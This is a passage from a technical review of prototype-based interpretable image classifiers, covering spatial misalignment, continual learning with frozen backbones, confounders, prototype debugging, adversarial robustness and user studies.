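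Convolutional networks have a milder form of the same problem, because each vector in the final grid depends on a wide area of the image.

#### Changing the background

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test whether a prototype's match depends on pixels outside the region it highlights, which they call spatial misalignment. For each bird picture, they find the prototype with the strongest match and draw a box around the region it highlights. They then alter the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each chosen to weaken the match. If the prototype used only the pixels inside the box, the match would not change.

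The table gives their results for ProtoPNet and two of its successors, then the results *ProtoQuant* reports for itself and for ProtoViT, another part-prototype transformer.

| Method | Fall in similarity (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoViT | 2.92 | 85.40 | 82.80 |
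| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 6.80 | 87.92 | 86.19 |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | 0.07 | 85.21 | 84.86 |

*ProtoQuant* reports worse figures for ProtoTree than the original ones, but they are identical to ProtoPNet's in all but one column, so they look like a copying error. The table above uses the original figures.

ProtoPNet's similarity fell by only 7.0% with a VGG-16 backbone, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to the smaller area that each VGG-16 vector covers. Transformers also do well, although by that reasoning they should do worst, since every patch can draw on the whole image. This is probably because the test measures how easily small adversarial changes to the background can disrupt a match, and a patch vector can contain a lot of background information and still be hard to disrupt.

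#### Removing everything else

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, use a more direct test. They remove all patches outside each highlighted region before passing it through the transformer, so its vectors can't contain information from the rest of the image. On CUB, this lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points for Zhu and colleagues' method, 40 for a transformer version of ProtoPNet, and 82 for ProtoViT, which fell almost to chance. Altering the background had lowered ProtoViT's accuracy by only 2.6 points.

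ProtoPFormer lost 48 points, so its design evidently did not keep the evidence local. In their overview of prototype formulations, Li and colleagues say that it uses separate prototypes for the whole image and for its parts, and that this is meant to avoid distraction by the rest of the image.

Part of these losses may instead occur because a transformer trained only on whole images copes badly with a handful of patches. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore retrained the last blocks and the classifier on isolated regions, which recovered only part of the accuracy.

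They also did the reverse, painting over a highlighted part with the picture's mean colour. With the existing methods, that part still kept 75% to 95% of its original evidence. A user would see a heat map on a bird's head and a score for how well the head matches, but most of that score would remain if the head were painted over.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) found a similar result with a method that explains predictions through named concepts. On ViT-B/16, concepts built from patch vectors could reconstruct the backbone's features, but their heat maps were diffuse and deleting the concepts had almost no effect. The paper gives a second reason for this, which is that the model classifies images from its overall vector and not from the patches.

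Tomczyk and colleagues did not test ProtoQuant or the gazelle classifier, but the same doubt applies to both because they take patch vectors from ordinary transformers. Deleting three habitat prototypes from the gazelle classifier does not remove any habitat information in the horn and neck vectors. Someone could check for such information in minutes by painting over the horns in the test pictures and measuring how far the horn prototypes' scores fall.

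#### Keeping the evidence local

Sacha and colleagues reduced the problem by hiding random rectangles in half of the training pictures. With this masking alone, ProtoPNet's similarity fell by 5.0% instead of 23.7% when the background changed, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 76.4% to 78.6%.

IsoPartFormer, a classifier by Tomczyk and colleagues, divides the object into six parts and encodes each from its own patches only. Since some evidence lies in how parts fit together, it also encodes each of the 15 possible pairs, and the explanation lists a pair's contribution separately from those of its two parts. The class score is the exact sum of these contributions. Painting over a part left it with 3% of its evidence. The rank correlation between a part's stated contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for competing methods.

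IsoPartFormer was more accurate on average across 11 datasets than existing explainable methods. The comparison is uneven, though, because its main version uses the giant DINOv2 backbone and the other methods used their own.

Both remedies train the backbone. IsoPartFormer finetunes the last four of its 40 blocks, because a part encoded without information from its surroundings has to be informative by itself. With a fully frozen backbone, one could still cut out the parts and encode each separately, which would take one pass per part. But Zhu and colleagues' method lost 33 points when parts were isolated, which suggests that accuracy would drop sharply. Whole-image prototypes avoid the problem only because they don't indicate where in the image the evidence lies.

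## Two tests of freezing: learning new classes and resisting misleading marks

Freezing a backbone prevents it from adapting to a new task but also protects it from being damaged by that task. Angelov and colleagues test for this benefit in two situations where finetuning tends to do harm: when new classes arrive after training, and when the training images carry marks that give away the class.

### How a network forgets

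Suppose a network has learned to tell ships from birds and must now learn cats, but the old pictures are no longer available. During training on cats alone, "cat" is always the right answer, so every step raises the score for cats and lowers the other two. The steps also change the backbone, which moves ships and birds to places in the feature space that the last layer wasn't trained to associate with them. The network soon labels almost everything "cat", a failure called catastrophic forgetting.

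Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Learning with Contrastive Vision Transformer*, measured how severe forgetting can be. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in ten groups of ten classes, one group at a time, and showed it each image only once. Without any countermeasure against forgetting, its final accuracy on all 100 classes was 5.77%. A network that recognised 58% of the images in the last group and none of the others would score about the same.

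The usual countermeasure is replay, which keeps some old images in a buffer and mixes them with the new ones during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues' method, CVT, replays up to 1,000 images. It also learns one vector per class, much like a prototype, and keeps training that vector after images of the class stop arriving. An older method, iCaRL, also replays images and gives a new image the label of the nearest class average.

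A frozen prototype classifier has no weights that learning a new class could overwrite. To add a cat class, one runs the cat pictures through the backbone, clusters the resulting features and stores the cluster centres. K-means runs on each class separately, so the prototypes for ships and birds do not change.

Angelov and colleagues illustrate this by following one CIFAR-10 picture of an aeroplane as the number of known classes grows from two to ten. Its three closest prototypes remain the same aeroplanes, at distances of 30.67, 30.79 and 31.06. Prototypes from the new classes only rank behind them, with a dog at 37.9 and later a horse at 35.3.

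Accuracy can still fall as classes are added, because a new prototype may be closer to an old image than the correct prototype is. Under winner-takes-all, a new class can turn a correct label for an old image into a wrong one, but never the reverse. Forgetting is usually measured as a method's best accuracy on a group of classes minus its final accuracy on that group. This measure counts the drop as forgetting even in a frozen classifier, where everything stored is intact.

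### One hundred classes in ten steps

The main test is class-incremental, meaning that classes arrive in groups and the classifier must choose among all classes seen so far without being told an image's group. Angelov and colleagues add the classes of CIFAR-100 ten at a time and use k-means centres as prototypes. The table gives the percentage accuracy at three points, and the accuracy of the same method when all classes are available from the start.

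| Backbone | 10 classes | 50 classes | 100 classes | All 100 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 97.34 | 88.00 | 82.20 | 82.18 |
| ResNet-101 | 94.29 | 78.67 | 69.93 | 70.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.20 | 73.49 | 64.18 | 64.07 |

The last two columns differ by at most 0.11 points, so learning the classes in stages has almost no effect on accuracy. Accuracy falls from left to right because the classifier has more classes to choose from.

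On Caltech-101, by contrast, accuracy with ViT-L rose from 94.53% with ten classes to 96.05% with all 101. Since new classes can't improve the results on old ones, the later classes must have been easier. On CIFAR-10, with classes added two at a time, accuracy fell from 99.65% to 95.01%. This is 1.47 points below the 96.48% that the same backbone reached when it had all ten classes at once. The procedure should give the same result either way, so some setting, such as the number of prototypes, probably differed.

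### The comparison with CVT and iCaRL

Angelov and colleagues compare their CIFAR-100 results with two figures from Wang, Liu and colleagues, 65.86% for CVT and 50.49% for iCaRL. In the journal version, Angelov and colleagues conclude that IDEAL with ViT-L beats CVT by 16.34 points. (They give its accuracy as 83.2% in one place, but as 82.20% in the results section and chart.) IDEAL also beats CVT with ResNet-101, by about four points, but falls 1.68 points short with ResNet-50.

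However, Wang, Liu and colleagues report each method's accuracy under two protocols, and the figures of 65.86% and 50.49% come from the easier one. In this "task-aware" protocol, the program is told which group of ten classes an image belongs to and only has to choose within that group. In the "task-free" protocol, it chooses among all 100 classes, as IDEAL does.

IDEAL's accuracy after the first step is also a choice among ten classes, so it gives an idea of how IDEAL would do in the easier test:

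| Method | Choice among 10 classes | Choice among 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| IDEAL, ViT-L | 97.34 (first group only) | 82.20 |
| IDEAL, ResNet-101 | 94.29 (first group only) | 69.93 |
| IDEAL, ResNet-50 | 92.20 (first group only) | 64.18 |
| CVT | 65.86 | 28.83 |
| iCaRL | 50.49 | 16.31 |
| No countermeasure | 37.44 | 5.77 |

Angelov and colleagues therefore understate their lead. On the task that IDEAL actually performs, even ResNet-50 is 35 points ahead of CVT.

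That lead is weak evidence about prototypes, though, because the backbones started from such different points. CVT has 8.9 million weights, and Wang, Liu and colleagues describe no pretraining for it. IDEAL's ResNets had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many of the same kinds of animals and objects as CIFAR-100, and ViT-L had been trained on billions of other pictures as well. The comparison meets none of the three conditions for a fair test proposed in *Class Incremental Learning with Self-Supervised Pre-Training and Prototype Learning* (2023): the pretrained model should not have been trained on any of the relevant categories, all methods should use the same network structure, and all should start from the same weights.

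iCaRL's poor result makes the same point. According to *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024), iCaRL was the first major use of the nearest-average rule in this field, so it decides in nearly the same way as IDEAL. But its backbone keeps training, and it reaches only 16.31%. Most of IDEAL's advantage must come from having good features at the start and leaving them alone.

Angelov and colleagues also store more for IDEAL, keeping 10,000 centres, while CVT and iCaRL keep 1,000 images. With ViT-L, the centres take up about 41 megabytes, compared with 3 megabytes for 1,000 CIFAR images. This difference matters less than it seems because accuracy on CIFAR-100 hardly depends on the number of centres, at least with ResNet-101.

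Another difference is that CVT and iCaRL saw each image only once, in batches of ten. That is not enough for k-means, so a method for a true stream would need something simpler.

### One average per class

The simplest such method does at least as well. *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (2022) averages the features that a frozen, pretrained transformer produces for each class, then gives each new image the class with the nearest average. It reached 83.70% on CIFAR-100 in ten steps and beat most of the more elaborate methods that started from the same transformer. It stores no images and can update the averages as new images arrive, so it also works on a stream.

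A year later, IDEAL reached 82.20% with 100 times as many prototypes. The 1.5-point difference suggests that clustering contributes little to accuracy in this test, but it doesn't show that one average is better than 100 centres, because the backbones may differ. Clustering may still help the explanation, since each centre represents only about five photographs instead of all 500.

*Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (2023) proposes almost the same baseline, called SimpleCIL, which uses the class averages as the weights of the last layer. The paper argues that a good method needs both generalisability, which comes with the pretrained model, and adaptivity, which comes from training on the new data. SimpleCIL has only generalisability but was still competitive.

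This was common practice by 2024. *Dual Prototypes for Adaptive Pre-Trained Model in Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) describes prototype classifiers as among the most widely used in the field and notes that freezing the pretrained weights prevents catastrophic forgetting.

Newer methods try to regain some adaptivity, which brings back part of the original problem. *Adapter Merging with Centroid Prototype Mapping for Scalable Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) trains an adapter, a small add-on to the backbone, for each new group of classes and then merges the adapters. Merging changes the feature space, so the stored averages of the old classes are no longer in the right place. Without the old images, the method can't recompute these averages, so it estimates where they should move.

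Replay remains a weaker option. In *Rehearsal-free and Task-free Online Continual Learning With Contrastive Prompt* (2025), replay with 200 stored images reached 53.63% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Wang, Liu and colleagues had measured only 20.41% for replay with 1,000 images, so the newer experiment probably started from a pretrained network. Accuracy on earlier groups in the newer experiment still fell an average of 45 points from its peak.

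### Classes the backbone can't tell apart

A frozen backbone is perfectly stable, but it can't learn new features. If it gives two kinds of mushroom the same features, adding more pictures or prototypes of each won't separate them. A network that kept training might learn to tell them apart.

*Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) makes this objection to pretrained features in general. It first confirms that the simple approach is strong. On features from a pretrained ResNet-18, classifying by the nearest class average scored 77.20% on CIFAR-10, against 76.0% for DSDM, a more complicated continual learning method. DSDM did better on CIFAR-100 and clearly worse on CORE-50. The paper then constructs a dataset on which the pretrained backbone prevents correct classification.

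The chest X-rays discussed earlier are, at least in part, a real example of such a case. CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101 contain the kinds of everyday objects and animals that fill ImageNet, so they are close to the most favourable tests for a frozen backbone. They don't show how the method performs when a hospital adds a disease that the backbone's training never required it to distinguish.

### Birds with coloured squares

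A confounder is a feature that appears with a class in the training images but has nothing to do with the class itself. If every training photo of a seagull shows the sea, a classifier can learn to recognise the sea instead of the bird.

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) studied this under controlled conditions in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, using five species from the CUB bird collection, three of them albatrosses. For three of the five species, they painted a square at a random position on every training image, with a different colour for each species. Every crested auklet, for example, got a blue square. The test images have no squares, so a classifier that learned to rely on them will do badly.

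Angelov and colleagues finetuned their backbones on the marked images for 15 epochs and compared them with the frozen versions, using 15 prototypes in each case. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Backbone | Prototypes | Frozen, clean | Frozen, marked | Finetuned, clean | Finetuned, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Cluster centres | 90.67 | 80.70 | 92.85 | 66.58 |
| ViT | Real images | 88.57 | 82.88 | 92.80 | 73.99 |
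| ResNet-50 | Cluster centres | 80.10 | 76.68 | 79.38 | 67.16 |
| ResNet-50 | Real images | 72.64 | 67.68 | 80.05 | 69.03 |
| VGG-16 | Cluster centres | 80.01 | 78.52 | 81.98 | 73.19 |
| VGG-16 | Real images | 72.11 | 64.13 | 78.90 | 71.00 |

With ViT and cluster centres, finetuning improves results slightly on clean images but worsens them greatly on marked ones, where the frozen version scores 14.12 points higher. The standard finetuned ViT, which has no prototypes, is affected just as badly and drops from 93.92 to 69.06. Prototypes therefore don't protect a model whose backbone has learned from the squares.

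Finetuning does not always hurt performance on confounded data, although Angelov and colleagues conclude in the journal version that it leads to "consistently inferior performance". In their own results with real images as prototypes, finetuned VGG-16 scores 6.87 points higher than frozen VGG-16, and finetuned ResNet-50 is slightly ahead of the frozen version, within the margin of error. The frozen features of these weaker backbones are so poor for single images that finetuning helps despite the squares.

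Freezing doesn't make the classifier immune to misleading marks. The frozen ViT with cluster centres loses about ten points when the training images are marked with squares. Frozen VGG-16 loses only 1.49, which reduces ViT's lead over it from 10.66 points to 2.18. The stronger backbone's features seem to capture the squares more clearly, perhaps because they capture most things better.

The test is also small, as Bontempelli and colleagues report about 20 test images per species. The score of the finetuned ViT with cluster centres varied by almost six points over five runs. The 14-point gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

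### Why freezing helps and where it can't

Suppose a backbone produced only two numbers per picture, one for the shape of the bird and one for the presence of a coloured square. The prototype for the black-footed albatross, a marked species, is at (1, 1), and the prototype for the unmarked sooty albatross is at (3, 0). A new picture of a black-footed albatross without a square is at (1, 0). It is 1 away from the correct prototype and 2 away from the wrong one, so the classifier classifies it correctly.

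Finetuning strengthens whatever features separate the classes in the training images, and a square separates them perfectly. If finetuning makes the second number five times as large, the correct prototype moves to (1, 5), while the new picture, which has no square, stays at (1, 0). The correct prototype is then 5 away from the picture and the wrong one is still 2 away, so the classifier now labels the picture "sooty albatross".

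Angelov and colleagues show such a case, in which the finetuned ViT labelled a black-footed albatross as a sooty albatross, and the image's three closest prototypes were all sooty albatrosses. The frozen ViT labelled it correctly, though by a tiny margin. They also measured how far the marked training images would have to move in the feature space to match the clean test images. The distance was larger in the finetuned space than in the frozen one, as the example would suggest.

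The same example shows why the frozen version still loses accuracy. If the original backbone gave the square a value of 2.5 instead of 1, the correct prototype would be 2.5 away and the bird would be misclassified even without finetuning. Freezing keeps the importance that pretraining gave to each feature, which helps only if pretraining gave the confounder little importance.

Testing with coloured squares favours the frozen backbone, because nothing in its original training connected them with birds. Sea, sky and branches, however, often appear in pictures of birds. A backbone trained on millions of pictures of seabirds over water may well place a picture of the sea close to a picture of a gull. Freezing would preserve that bias, whereas finetuning on well-chosen images might reduce it. Angelov and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that pretrained feature spaces may be biased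 or unfair.

Bontempelli and colleagues devised a harder test, using bird species whose natural backgrounds mislead a classifier. To find these species, they trained one network on the birds alone and another on the whole pictures, then tested both on pictures with the backgrounds swapped between species. They chose the species for which the two networks' results differed most. Angelov and colleagues used only the painted squares, so it remains unknown whether a frozen backbone resists natural backgrounds as well.

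### Correcting a classifier through its prototypes

A person may be able to see that a prototype classifier has learned a confounder by looking at its prototypes. If every prototype of the crested auklet has a blue square, for example, something is wrong with the training images. A linear probe trained on the same images would not reveal the problem in this way.

The easiest correction is to delete the prototype. With winner-takes-all, this affects only the images whose closest prototype was the deleted one. A user can list those images beforehand and check their new labels. Deletion works well for a single bad example, such as a mislabelled picture or an X-ray with writing on it.

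Deleting examples doesn't work when the confounder is in all of them, as with the squares, because no auklets would be left. The user would have to find unmarked pictures, or paint over the squares and run the edited pictures through the backbone again. Neither requires training. In the two-number example, the black-footed albatross prototype would move from (1, 1) to its correct position, (1, 0). Painting over a natural background is harder, since the edited picture may look unlike anything the backbone was trained on.

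#### Removing or revising part prototypes

Part prototypes allow more precise corrections, because a user can reject a patch of sky and keep the bird's head. Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022), in *But that's not why*, tried both removing and revising prototypes in a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species. They found that an average of 206 of these prototypes didn't overlap with a bird at all.

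For removal, they switched off these prototypes and retrained the last layer. Accuracy went from 77.8% to 77.6%, a difference within the noise. For revision, they kept the same number of prototypes and added a penalty that pushes each prototype away from the rejected ones, which they call antitypes. The penalty grows with ProtoPNet's similarity score between a prototype and an antitype.

After one round, between 38 and 77 prototypes still showed only background. None of them was on its old patch, so they had moved from one irrelevant feature to another. Getting rid of them all took five rounds and about 350 clicks. The clicks were simulated from outlines of the birds, so nobody knows yet how reliably people would make the same choices. At the end, 1,583 prototypes lay at least three quarters on the bird, up from 1,077, and accuracy was 74.9%.

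The drop of almost three points may not mean that the correction made the classifier worse. The test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, so albatrosses are as likely to appear over water in both, and relying on the water raises a classifier's score. Accuracy on pictures from elsewhere would be a better measure of whether the correction helped.

Gerstenberger and colleagues report that revision also gives good results when the backbone's weights are fixed, so a user could apply it in a frozen feature space. But the experiments with isolated parts showed that a prototype that has moved onto the bird's head may still respond to the background.

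#### Teaching the network what to forget

Bontempelli and colleagues go further and retrain the network itself. Their method, ProtoPDebug, shows the user each prototype with the training images that match it best. The user can mark a match as a confounder, in which case the method cuts out the patch and adds it to a forbidden list, or as a good feature to keep. The network then trains to minimise

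ordinary ProtoPNet loss + λ₁ · F − λ₂ · R

F is the strongest match between a class's prototypes and its forbidden patches, averaged over the classes. R is the weakest match with the patches worth keeping, averaged in the same way. λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of F and R. The last term is meant to stop the network from forgetting its good prototypes during retraining, a smaller version of the forgetting that can occur when it learns new classes.

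On the bird images with coloured squares, ProtoPDebug needed only one forbidden patch per colour to match a network trained on clean images. A competing method, IAIA-BL, didn't reach that level even with hand-drawn masks for every training image. A mask applies only to one image, whereas forbidding a blue square penalizes blue squares in every image.

Natural confounders were harder to remove. On five species with misleading backgrounds, the first prototypes included branches and sky. After the user rejected the branches for one species, the network started using a chain that also appeared in that species' pictures. The user accepted all the prototypes after two rounds of corrections, and the average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62, though one species did slightly worse.

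The method also raised the F1 score for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays from 0.26 to 0.54. The training set had only 250 positive images, and the test images came from other collections, so shortcuts such as writing on the X-rays no longer worked. The final classifier is still weak. A program that labelled every test image positive would score 0.51, if the F1 score is for the positive cases.

Other work combines these approaches. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* lets people switch off unwanted part prototypes, such as one for text in an X-ray, in a classifier for fractures and skin cancer. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks Through Intervention* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses models that first predict named concepts. An expert removes the misleading concepts, and the model then retrains on rebalanced data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the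 class.

All these corrections depend on someone noticing the confounder. A blue square is easy to see, but a hospital's X-ray machine may leave a trace that no radiologist would notice in a prototype. When the prototype is a whole picture, a user who rejects it also can't specify whether the problem was the water, the light or the bird.

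## Whether the examples explain the decision

Anyone can check the last step of a frozen prototype classifier. In the earlier example of an Abyssinian cat, the closest stored photograph was 26.09 away and showed another Abyssinian, so the label was "Abyssinian". That distance is the square root of about 681, the sum of the squared differences between 768 pairs of coordinates. A user could print all 768 differences and account for the distance exactly, but nobody could say what most of the coordinates stand for.

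In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) turn this objection into a condition that prototypes must meet to explain a decision. Two images must be close in the feature space exactly when they look similar to a person. People can explain a decision to each other by pointing to a similar case because they both see the same similarity. If a network's distances reflect something else, the user has to understand the features themselves, which was the original problem.

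### A separate problem?

Angelov and colleagues largely concede the point but treat it as a separate problem. They suggest one could solve it with backbones that are interpretable throughout, such as the B-cos network, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022.

An ordinary unit in a neural network computes w·v, the sum of its inputs v weighted by w. A B-cos unit scales w to length 1 and multiplies the sum by |cos(v, w)|^(B − 1), where B is greater than 1. The cosine is 1 when v and w point in the same direction, so the output is large only if the input resembles the weights. For any image x, the whole network then amounts to a single matrix W(x) applied to the pixels. Its features are f = W(x)·x, so one can calculate how much each pixel contributed to them.

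With such a backbone, a prototype classifier could explain a comparison pixel by pixel. If p is the closest Abyssinian prototype and q the closest Bengal, the difference between their squared distances from the new cat is

|f − q|² − |f − p|² = 2(p − q)·f + |q|² − |p|²

For a given pair of prototypes, the last two terms are constant and the first is a sum over the pixels, so one could map which parts of the photograph put the cat closer to the Abyssinian than to the Bengal. This map would be much more informative than the distance alone, but the user would still have to work out what about the ears or the carpet mattered.

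Angelov and colleagues don't try this. All five of their backbones are ordinary networks, so their reply describes a possible improvement but doesn't answer the objection to the existing system. An engineer can treat the two problems separately by replacing the backbone and keeping the rest of the method, but a user can't, because "this is an Abyssinian because it resembles this photograph" is informative only to the extent that the user knows what the network treats as resemblance.

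Angelov and colleagues also claim more than their reply supports when they write that IDEAL "transforms a given non-interpretable latent space into an interpretable one". IDEAL leaves a frozen space unchanged and adds a record of which stored images decided a label and what would happen without them. This record is useful whether or not the distances make sense to people, but how much more the examples explain depends on how well the distances match the similarities people see.

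### Crafted noise and compressed pictures

Hoffmann and colleagues tested both halves of their condition on ProtoPNet, using the 200 bird species of CUB and three backbones.

They first checked whether closeness in the feature space implies visible similarity. They took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on a bird's head. Then they adjusted the pixels to weaken that match and strengthen a match elsewhere. They changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the altered picture looks the same to a person. In their main example, the head prototype ended up matching the bird's stomach better than it had matched the head, while the predicted species stayed correct.

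Hoffmann and colleagues tried this on 200 test images, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. They counted an image as a success if at least one of the five moved to a different place, which happened for 99.5% of images with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This count is generous, because if the five attempts were independent, success rates of about 65% and 41% per prototype would produce those figures. Even so, if someone can move a prototype 41% of the time without visibly changing the picture, the prototype is not reliable evidence of what the picture shows.

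The second experiment tested whether images that look alike are also close in the network's feature space. JPEG compression makes image files smaller and leaves faint traces in the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen species to 20% quality and left the other 100 species alone, as might happen when pictures come from different sources. The table gives the accuracy in percent. For the last column, they trained new networks and compressed each training image with a probability of one half, whatever its species.

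| Backbone | Test images compressed like the training images | Original test images | Original test images, after random compression in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.19 | 44.75 | 76.32 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.14 | 46.12 | 77.70 |
| VGG-19 | 81.08 | 49.60 | 76.30 |

The pictures of the 100 uncompressed species are the same in both tests, so the whole drop between the first two columns comes from the other 100. On those, accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points, to between 10% and 20%. The explanations changed too, since the highest-scoring prototypes for a compressed picture were generally not the same as those for the original. The compression misled the classifier as the coloured squares did in the confounder test, but a user looking at the prototypes would see only birds and wouldn't notice the compression.

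#### What carries over to frozen backbones

Some of these problems come from ProtoPNet's design. IDEAL compares whole images, so a prototype's match cannot move from a head to a stomach. ProtoPNet also adds up the scores of many prototypes, so its explanation could become absurd while the label stayed right. Under winner-takes-all, the closest prototype decides the label, so noise that makes a prototype of another class the closest one makes both the explanation and the label wrong.

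The underlying weakness is general, though. When Hoffmann and colleagues used noise of the same size to change the predicted label instead of the explanation, the accuracy of both ResNet versions fell to 0%. Freezing a backbone doesn't protect it against such noise, and an attacker can download many popular backbones and work out the noise in advance. Angelov and colleagues mention attacks on the features or the distances as a risk but don't test any.

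The compression result probably also holds with a frozen backbone, though more weakly, as with the coloured squares. The backbone can't learn to rely on compression artifacts, but if its features respond to them at all, the prototypes of the compressed species will differ from clean pictures of the same birds.

Both of Hoffmann and colleagues' remedies train the backbone. Training on noisy images reduced the success rate of the noise experiment to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 20 points. Training with random compression restored most of the accuracy on clean pictures and made the ranking of the prototypes much steadier. With a frozen backbone, a user who knew about the difference could instead save every picture, stored or new, at the same quality before computing its features. This would probably remove most of the difference.

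### Birds explained by cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced the prototype vectors of a bird classifier built with ProtoViT, a part-prototype transformer, with the closest patch vectors from photographs of cars. The classifier still recognised birds with 85% accuracy, about the same as *ProtoQuant* reports for ProtoViT with its normal prototypes.

Car patches can replace bird parts as the stored examples because only the stored vector affects the score. Some car patches apparently have vectors close enough to those of the bird parts that the classifier can use them in much the same way. A user who sees a whole car beside a sparrow will notice that something is wrong. But Baniecki and Biecek warn that the substitution may be hard to spot when the display shows only small patches, and that people tend to see the resemblance they expect.

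One could run the same test on a frozen whole-image classifier within minutes by replacing each stored bird with the closest photograph of a car and keeping the bird's label. Accuracy would probably collapse, because two kinds of sparrow are much more similar to each other than to a car. If accuracy did not collapse, the pictures in the explanation would hardly matter.

Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in a prototype classifier for skin lesions. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes the prediction whenever the image contains a certain mark. In one version, the label changes from benign to malignant while the user still sees the original explanation. In another, the explanation also changes and draws attention away from the mark. An attacker has to influence the training to do this, so with a frozen backbone, the main danger comes from whoever trained the backbone. Looking at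 the stored examples may not reveal the backdoor.

### Prototypes replaced with random ones

If the stored examples explain a decision, replacing them with meaningless ones should ruin the classifier. In two recent studies, it made little difference.

In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) built on the digit network of Li, Liu and colleagues, which uses a decoder to turn prototypes into pictures. They fixed the prototypes at random points in the feature space and trained everything else. The network was about as accurate as with learned prototypes, and the decoder produced sharp pictures of digits from the random points. The encoder and decoder had evidently learned to arrange the digits around those points during training.

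García-Cuesta and colleagues then trained a network with four prototypes to separate the digit 0 from all other digits, and it reached 99.83% accuracy. One prototype looks like a clear 0, and the 12 test images closest to it are all 0s. Yet the network's learned weights link this prototype 66% to "other" and 34% to 0.

The 12 images still got the right label, probably because the network multiplies each weight by a distance. A prototype very close to the image therefore contributes almost nothing, and the other three prototypes determine the label. The picture is still misleading, since anyone who sees a 0 would count it as evidence for "0". IDEAL can't have this flaw because it has no class weights. Each prototype takes the label of the training images behind it, so a picture of a 0 can support "other" only if somebody mislabelled it.

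In the second study, *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?*, random or shuffled prototypes worked about as well as the real ones. Each prototype is a set of 45 numbers describing an object's shape, not an image, and a small trained network converts the frozen image features into 45 numbers of the same kind. The real descriptions helped somewhat on HOPE, a set of household objects, where the small network on its own scored 45.9% with them and 43.1% after shuffling. The advantage disappeared when the study combined the small network with ordinary image prototypes, and it didn't appear with a second backbone.

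Both studies place a trainable component between the image and the prototypes, and this component can learn to match images to almost any set of targets. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. IDEAL has no such component. The scan study includes a case much closer to IDEAL, in which the prototypes are averages of images and the classifier compares them directly with the frozen features. Shuffling these prototypes among the classes reduced accuracy from 56.0% to 1.3% on one collection, from 39.9% to 2.1% on HOPE and from 80.3% to 1.0% on a set of industrial parts.

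This had to happen, because every image that used to get the right label now gets a wrong one. The result confirms that such a classifier's decisions depend on its stored examples, which is a minimum requirement for the examples to explain those decisions. It doesn't show what makes an image close to a stored example.

#### The same objects with and without their surroundings

Another test in the same study gives some idea of what affects the distances. The stored images show each HOPE object cut out from its surroundings. The 915 test images show the objects in real scenes, and the study classified each one twice, once unchanged and once with everything except the object replaced by white. The table gives percent accuracy with frozen features from DINOv2-giant.

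| How the classifier decides | Object on white | Object in its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Closest class average | 83.2 | 39.9 |
| Closest of eight k-means centres per class | 86.1 | 41.0 |
| Closest stored image | 86.3 | 40.8 |
| Linear classifier | 90.3 | 45.4 |
| Comparison of patches | 92.9 | 77.4 |

The first three rows use whole-image prototypes in a frozen space, much like IDEAL's. For at least 45% of the test images, the closest stored image gave the correct label when the surroundings were removed but a wrong one when they were left in. The linear classifier lost about as much accuracy, so the problem lies in the features. The problem also depends on the backbone, since class averages fell only from 87.9% to 74.5% with a different one, MetaCLIP-H.

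A user who sees a mustard bottle beside its closest match will compare the two objects, but the distance between the pictures also depends on the table and anything in front of the bottle. The test probably exaggerates this effect, because none of the stored pictures had any surroundings. In most collections, new and stored pictures have similar backgrounds. Accuracy then stays high, but two pictures are also likely to be close partly because of their backgrounds.

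### Studies with people

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people can use explanations of this kind. Its 19 online studies, with 50 participants each, compared four methods. Two produce heat maps: GradCAM, which explains an existing network, and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, use part prototypes. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The prototype studies used photographs of birds without species names, so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

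In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw four predictions, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for birds, in percent. The last column covers only images that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Method | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Picked the correct one of four |
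|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

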